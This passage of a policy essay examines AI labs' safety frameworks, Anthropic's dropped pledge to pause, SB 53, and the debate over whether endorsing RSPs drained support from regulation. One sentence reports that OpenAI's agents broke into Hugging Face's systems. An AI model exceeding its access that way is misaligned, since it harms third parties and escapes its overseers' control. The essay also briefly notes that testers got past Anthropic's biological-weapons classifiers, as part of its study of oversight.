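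Thomas dates internal discussion of something like the new approach to January 2025. Version 2.2, with its "public commitment", came out that May. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, but outsiders had spent about a year relying on a promise that some of the people responsible for it were trying to remove.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He does not argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would, and he thanks it for announcing the change before the old policy became an obstacle. Habryka's view is similar. He thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that it should never have published it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic now has only statements of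 intent, and that people must decide how far to trust its leaders.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh connected the rewrite to the original dispute, saying that Anthropic and its staff had used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas partly accepted the point about recruitment. On regulation, he said the aim had been to make if-then commitments easier to write into law by showing that they worked. This failed because politics changed, other companies did not adopt enough of the substance, and nobody could specify sensible thresholds years in advance.

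Thomas reasonably counts that last discovery as a partial success, because a voluntary trial had exposed a bad idea before it became law. But the trial tested a company acting alone, under competitive pressure, and judging itself. A threshold that Anthropic found too hard to observe while its rivals went ahead might work much better in a law that applied to all of them. Vague thresholds would still be a problem in any law.

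### Where the policies changed what companies did

The RSP may still have had some effect. Anthropic mostly followed it in the first year and published a list of its shortfalls in October 2024. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had omitted standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to provide the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

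After missing requirements in its policy, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It noted in the new policy that its methods could not support confident predictions about the safety margin. One of the two lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility. These changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often poor, but they also show that Anthropic could relax a requirement after missing it.

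The best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's conduct is its use of ASL-3 safeguards from May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its new model would not help people build biological weapons, so it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. It blocked dangerous material with classifiers, separate models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. Karnofsky says this took work from many parts of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure that partners selling access to Claude applied the same rules. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like the RSP.

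Karnofsky led the rewrite and has a stake in showing that RSPs work, but he is unsure whether the classifiers deserved so much effort. Outsiders disagree about how strong they are. Habryka thought a determined person could get round any model's protections in about ten hours, but the test he cited concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. Someone involved in that test said that his team later got past the biological safeguards too, though it took about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it.

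The security half of ASL-3 is a weaker example. Version 2.2, also in May 2025, narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed the aim was to stop even skilled employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its main new measure, limits on how much data can leave its systems. The policy made Anthropic spend more on security, but Anthropic also lowered part of the standard towards what it could achieve.

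The Roadmap is too new to judge in the same way. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, a system that finds ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. This fits Karnofsky's view that ambitious but achievable goals get more done than unachievable ones, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

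OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and the version OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had found a dangerous capability, announced it under a published framework and withheld it from most customers, much as METR had proposed in 2023.

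OpenAI may also have had reasons for caution other than the framework. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and any developer would have had reason to be careful after that. OpenAI also began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical, so the threshold affected the terms of the release but did not prevent it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack. If so, the attack exposed weaknesses that the framework had not addressed.

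### A threshold reached without a promise to pause

Anthropic's new policy was also tested in November 2026. One of its thresholds would be crossed by AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the rate at which capabilities improve. The old policy had a similar threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of progress, and Karnofsky wrote that declaring that a model had crossed it would have required a pause or slowdown.

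On 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation in which Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of the report and the RSP, the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

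Five days later, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had determined the threshold was met, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but they show that even a threshold defined by a number leaves much room for judgement.

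METR's role is an improvement on 2023, when no outsider had this kind of access. METR had helped design RSPs and still disagreed with Anthropic in public. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the many redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

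In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

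The six-week delay counts against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said in February that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors went ahead. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay before one training run may not meet that condition, and Karnofsky thought that meeting the old security requirements might take years. But Anthropic did accept a real delay so that its safeguards could improve, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve.

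The delay does not show that a policy can bind a company. Anthropic chose the standard, decided how long to wait, and could have chosen otherwise without breaking any promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's measures as voluntary actions. Anthropic was also under other pressures. One of its researchers had resigned in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and the company was about to sell shares to the public or had just done so. At the stock market launch on 19 November, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). That pledge is broader than anything in the 2023 policy, but it includes no test that an outsider could use to check whether Anthropic had kept it.

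### What SB 53 can enforce

SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law lets a company drop such a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons, and Anthropic published both on the day version 3.0 of its RSP took effect. The law enforces a different document, but the change would have met this requirement even if the law had enforced the RSP.

The law does stop a company from quietly ignoring its framework, because the company has to change a promise publicly to avoid a penalty for breaking it. That at least gives critics, journalists and legislators a chance to respond. The rule against false statements may help less. Employees who said in 2023 that Anthropic was committed to pausing were describing its policy at the time, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove they lied just because the company later changed that policy.

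A company can also choose how much of its safety policy to make enforceable. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI legislation, calls Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework weaker than the RSP and says it contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz sets out his criticisms and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei cited costly decisions such as supporting SB 53, filtering biological material aggressively and delaying the release of a model called Mythos.

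Calvin's point matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can buy access. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it handles risks from internal use, but the description doesn't have to include any commitments. If a company puts its ambitious goals in its RSP and its enforceable duties in the compliance document, it can miss the goals without breaking the law.

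Anthropic's own proposals differ on how much power the government should have over developers. Amodei has called for a law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. But Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

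## How much the advocates' endorsement itself changed

Safety frameworks might have had the same effects on companies and legislators without public praise from METR, Christiano, Karnofsky or Hubinger. Williams and Freund call company frameworks a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, but that is an effect of the policies themselves. Anyone who blames or credits the endorsers has to show that their support made a difference. It could have changed what companies wrote in their policies, made officials trust those policies, or drawn people and money away from something better.

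Companies would probably have published some kind of policy without the advocates' endorsement. The British government asked for such policies in September 2023, and by October OpenAI was working on one under a different name. But METR was advising several parties at the time, so it may have influenced even these policies.

### What the endorsers contributed as authors

The endorsers' influence is clearest in the design of the policies. Karnofsky says in his February 2026 essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the basic idea. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he had been refining and advocating for the idea.

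The advocates also seem to have made the policies more ambitious. Karnofsky and METR proposed goals based on what would make the risk low, without first asking what a company could achieve. Karnofsky assumed companies would push back on anything impossible. He doubted that a company could protect its model weights from a state if powerful AI arrived very soon, but thought it useful to agree that such protection was desirable and work out the rest later. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design if he had known how hard the policies would be to revise.

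A policy written by Anthropic alone might therefore have committed the company to less and stayed in force longer. The endorsers had this effect through drafting and private advice, and they could have done both without the public praise that the critics mainly object to.

### Whether anyone relied on their names

In the clearest case of an official using an endorser's name, Wiener's office quoted Christiano in September 2023 in support of a bill that would have made such policies compulsory. Christiano's reputation therefore helped the campaign for legislation.

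The simplest version of the charge, that Christiano's and Karnofsky's posts put responsible scaling on the agenda, can't be true of Britain. Officials there had asked companies for their policies weeks before the posts appeared, and the government published its list of recommended practices on the same day as Karnofsky's post. Private conversations might have put it on the agenda, though.

Newsom's veto message and Burnham's evidence to MPs don't cite the endorsers as a reason to wait, though advisers may have read things the politicians never mentioned.

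At least one journalist treated METR as an authority when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Billy Perrigo of *TIME* reported the reaction of METR's Chris Painter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and it was not reassuring. Painter liked the new emphasis on public risk reports, but he said the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

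Other people in AI safety had more reason than officials to care who supported RSPs. In October 2023, Habryka debated the policies in a dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, with Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had defended some of the advocates against the charge of lying. Habryka feared that RSPs would get people "off of Anthropic's back" and win over leaders in the field, and that the most important safeguards would then never materialize. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. He suggested withholding full endorsement until Anthropic had produced them.

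Habryka doubted that withholding endorsement would achieve much. He said most people in AI safety already worked for the companies building the most advanced models, and he expected their endorsements to count for more each year while his counted for less. He thought that if he waited to object, too many careers would soon depend on good relations with the companies for the field to speak up.

He has turned out to be partly right. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards within the two years, so Greenblatt's condition was not met. But Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic by the time it replaced the old policy, writes that the policy never gave much detail about ASL-4 and ASL-5. Many people objected loudly in 2026, so the field could still criticize Anthropic.

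People who made decisions because of the endorsement are harder to find. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay said that many had relied on the promise to pause when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised how few specific examples he had seen. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who regretted some of the company's early rhetoric, thought the RSP had played some role in recruitment, but a smaller one than the earlier impression that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. Ruben Bloom recalled employees giving him that earlier assurance in 2022 to justify working there, and said the RSP later replaced it as the story for Anthropic's safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the policy had helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors. Thomas declined to comment on that.

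In most of these examples, Anthropic employees were vouching for their own company. Of the four endorsers, only Hubinger worked there in 2023. Someone who joined Anthropic because a future colleague called the RSP binding might not have heard what METR or Christiano thought of it.

### The argument over talent and money

In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Habryka made a different charge, which could hold even if no official was misled. He wrote that, about three years earlier, the AI safety community had to choose between two plans. One was to tell policymakers that AI was advancing too fast and ask them to slow it down immediately, chiefly by limiting the computing power used for training. The other was to seek if-then commitments, which people who doubted the danger could accept.

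He argued that most of the community's resources went into the second plan. METR and Apollo, another organization that tests models, would supply the "ifs", while people inside companies and governments would work on the "thens". He called this the decision that had most affected where people in AI safety worked, and estimated that around 60 per cent of talent and funding had moved to such plans. He considered the effort a huge waste and declared if-then commitments dead.

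He overstated part of his case when he wrote that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments, since 16 companies did so at Seoul in 2024, though only weakly. One respondent said that he had left out a lot of research on reducing and understanding misalignment, and that METR and Apollo had turned away from the if-then strategy at least a year earlier.

Karnofsky answered that the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at nearly every point. He said that evaluations have other uses and that most people in AI safety work on neither evaluations nor if-then commitments. Habryka agreed about the order but thought evaluations became fashionable only when RSPs did. He had assessed grants to METR and Apollo and talked to people considering jobs there, and he remembered the case for RSPs being central to those conversations. This is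 first-hand evidence that the policies influenced some people's choices, though he said he was not overwhelmingly confident about the timing.

Habryka's numbers are less persuasive. He had estimated that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic, and that most safety work there was oriented around the RSP. Karnofsky said this did not sound "remotely right", because the policy had given a framework to much work that would have made sense without it. Habryka then lowered his estimate to about 15 to 20 per cent of the work at Anthropic.

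On those figures, the RSP accounts for at most a tenth of the field's talent through Anthropic (a fifth of a half). To reach 60 per cent of the whole field, everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on if-then plans. The 60 per cent figure could still be roughly right for people and money outside the companies, which may be what Habryka meant.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, countered that only two or three of METR's current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter recognized about half of METR's staff from the AI safety scene and listed 14 people, including Barnes. Barnes went through the list and replied that many had been students, part-time contractors or grantmakers, but she conceded that an earlier wording of her claim had been an overstatement. For contrast, she named 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had years of technical safety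 experience.

Barnes makes a good case that METR took few experienced technical researchers from other safety projects. But Habryka did not think the field lacked such researchers, and he considered generalists, entrepreneurs and people who communicate well much more valuable. A campaign to persuade legislators would have needed these people. A former grantmaker who joined METR was no loss to technical research but might have been useful to such a campaign. Nobody in the exchange counted how many such people would have become campaigners.

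### Which kind of law found more support

How much harm the endorsement did also depends on what the alternative would have achieved. Habryka claimed that politicians had shown substantially less interest in conditional rules than in what he called direct risk regulation. Karnofsky had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs or slowing AI down immediately, and more interest in rules built around evaluations.

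Habryka and Karnofsky were partly talking about different things. Habryka said he meant measures that affect companies as soon as they come into force, such as liability for harm, licensing, taxes on chips and a moratorium on building data centres. He considered the EU's AI Act closer to this group, and said SB 1047's liability provisions were the closest his side had come to success in the United States. Karnofsky thought it unfair to compare such a broad category with something as specific as an RSP. If the comparison was between laws meant to slow AI and laws based on RSPs, he said, laws meant to slow AI had made no progress, while SB 53 and the European Code of Practice had significant elements based on RSPs.

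SB 1047 does not fully fit either side's account. Habryka said the bill did not depend on evaluations, but the protocol it required had to include a testing procedure. Its other duties applied whether or not a model had reached a particular capability.

Karnofsky's argument about what became law is stronger than Habryka's. Habryka is right that no US legislature has required a company to stop when a test shows a dangerous capability, which was the central idea of an if-then commitment. But Habryka acknowledged that his evidence came mainly from proposals by concerned members of Congress, because so little had passed. Someone who had campaigned for a conditional AI treaty saw no appetite for either approach and thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to lobbying and raising public awareness.

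Neither man claimed that campaigners could have won a pause in 2023. Habryka said that a sudden, coordinated pause had never seemed feasible to him, and that he wanted regulation to slow progress gradually. His argument assumes only that more direct advocacy would have produced stronger law by now. Whether a federal law was achievable in 2023 is unsettled.

### How supporters of RSPs judged their own advocacy

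One person replied to Habryka, "I think your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine." This was probably Greenblatt, since the reply compared views the two had set out in an earlier post. The commenter planned to write about how and why he had been wrong, but still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's new comment. In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt had thought it plausible that good RSPs could cut the risk fivefold. In 2025, after Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before activating ASL-3, he wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt’s Shortform* that auditing, public risk assessment and greater transparency from the companies were the bare minimum before anyone could trust such policies to keep the public safe.

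Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from Habryka's. He wrote that some of his original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable because there had been much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, but he thought this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He also changed his mind about a pause. In 2023, he had said that the world would pause then if it were up to him. He now thinks a global pause that year would have been worse than one at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied it, because it would have prevented a lot of useful safety research with almost no reduction in risk.

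In a footnote to his essay, he recalls that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation seemed roughly at their peak, soon after Bengio and Hinton had begun to warn publicly about catastrophe and shortly before the Bletchley summit. He offers this to explain why he expected more from governments, but it also helps the critics. If the endorsement did weaken the demand for law, it did so when that demand had the best chance of succeeding.

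Hubinger no longer expected the policies to become regulation, and said people should now "downweight" the case for RSPs. In 2023 he had thought there was a substantial chance Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market on the question stood at about zero by April 2026. Barnes, by contrast, thought what she described as METR's purpose, keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe, had stayed much the same, though she allowed that METR might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

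Greenblatt, Karnofsky and Hubinger changed their minds about whether the policies worked or what governments would do. Neither they nor Barnes said that endorsing RSPs had made officials less willing to legislate. All four may be poor judges of that, because advocates rarely hear from officials who have stopped worrying.

### Backing the policies while pressing for law

Supporting RSPs did not prevent anyone from supporting legislation. Christiano did both within weeks. Bengio and colleagues asked for if-then commitments and licensing in the same paper. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 and argued for it by citing the companies' existing practice. Even Habryka appreciated that METR's staff had become more willing to call directly for regulation.

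In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt urged people worried about catastrophic risks to consider jobs at policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, a co-sponsor of SB 1047. He was impressed by how much such groups had achieved against heavy spending by large technology companies, but he worried that people neglected this work because it seemed lower in status. His worry fits Habryka's complaint that evaluations had become the field's most prestigious work.

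It was easier to support both RSPs and a pause in principle than to emphasize both. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger welcomed pause advocacy because it built public support for regulation, but said it lacked a coherent policy position and presented RSPs as the concrete proposal it needed. A reader could reasonably take this as advice to campaign for RSPs instead of a pause. Campos asked Karnofsky to put his statement about wanting the world to pause at the top of METR's post, where people reading about the policies would see it. METR had edited the post but had not gone that far.

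Habryka said that in 2024 and 2025, people working on policy largely failed to make the case for existential risk directly to policymakers because they were busy with evaluations and company policies. His account is incomplete, since SB 1047 was before the California legislature for much of 2024 and its supporters openly warned of catastrophe. Some safety advocates pressed for legislation while others worked on RSPs. It is unclear how many more would have pressed for legislation without RSPs.

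### What would measure the effect

Government papers could show whether officials trusted the policies because safety advocates had endorsed them. The most useful would be briefings for Donelan before Bletchley, drafts of the British list of recommended practices, and advice to ministers on whether to delay the AI bill. If these cite METR or Christiano as evidence that companies were managing the risks, the charge becomes much stronger. If they cite only the companies and the government's own testing institute, the endorsers had little to do with the delay.

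Interviews could reveal what officials never wrote down. Researchers could ask staff in Wiener's office, the British technology department and Congress where they first heard of responsible scaling, whom they believed about it, and whether they knew that the same people wanted binding rules. Researchers should ask the last question without suggesting an answer, because almost anyone will now say they always knew voluntary policies were not enough.

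One could test the claim that if-then commitments drove funding for evaluations against grant records, starting with those of Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked in 2023. If the claim is right, grants to METR, Apollo and similar groups should have risen faster after September 2023 than grants for other safety research, and the written reasons for them should mention RSPs. An increase in these grants would prove little by itself, because interest in AI safety was growing quickly that year.

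METR's and Apollo's applicant records from 2023 and 2024 could do the same for talent, especially if applicants said what they would have done otherwise. Barnes mentioned that, for personal reasons, several of METR's recruits had few other options at the time. If most of the others would have gone to Anthropic or into technical research, RSPs drew very little talent away from the campaign for legislation.
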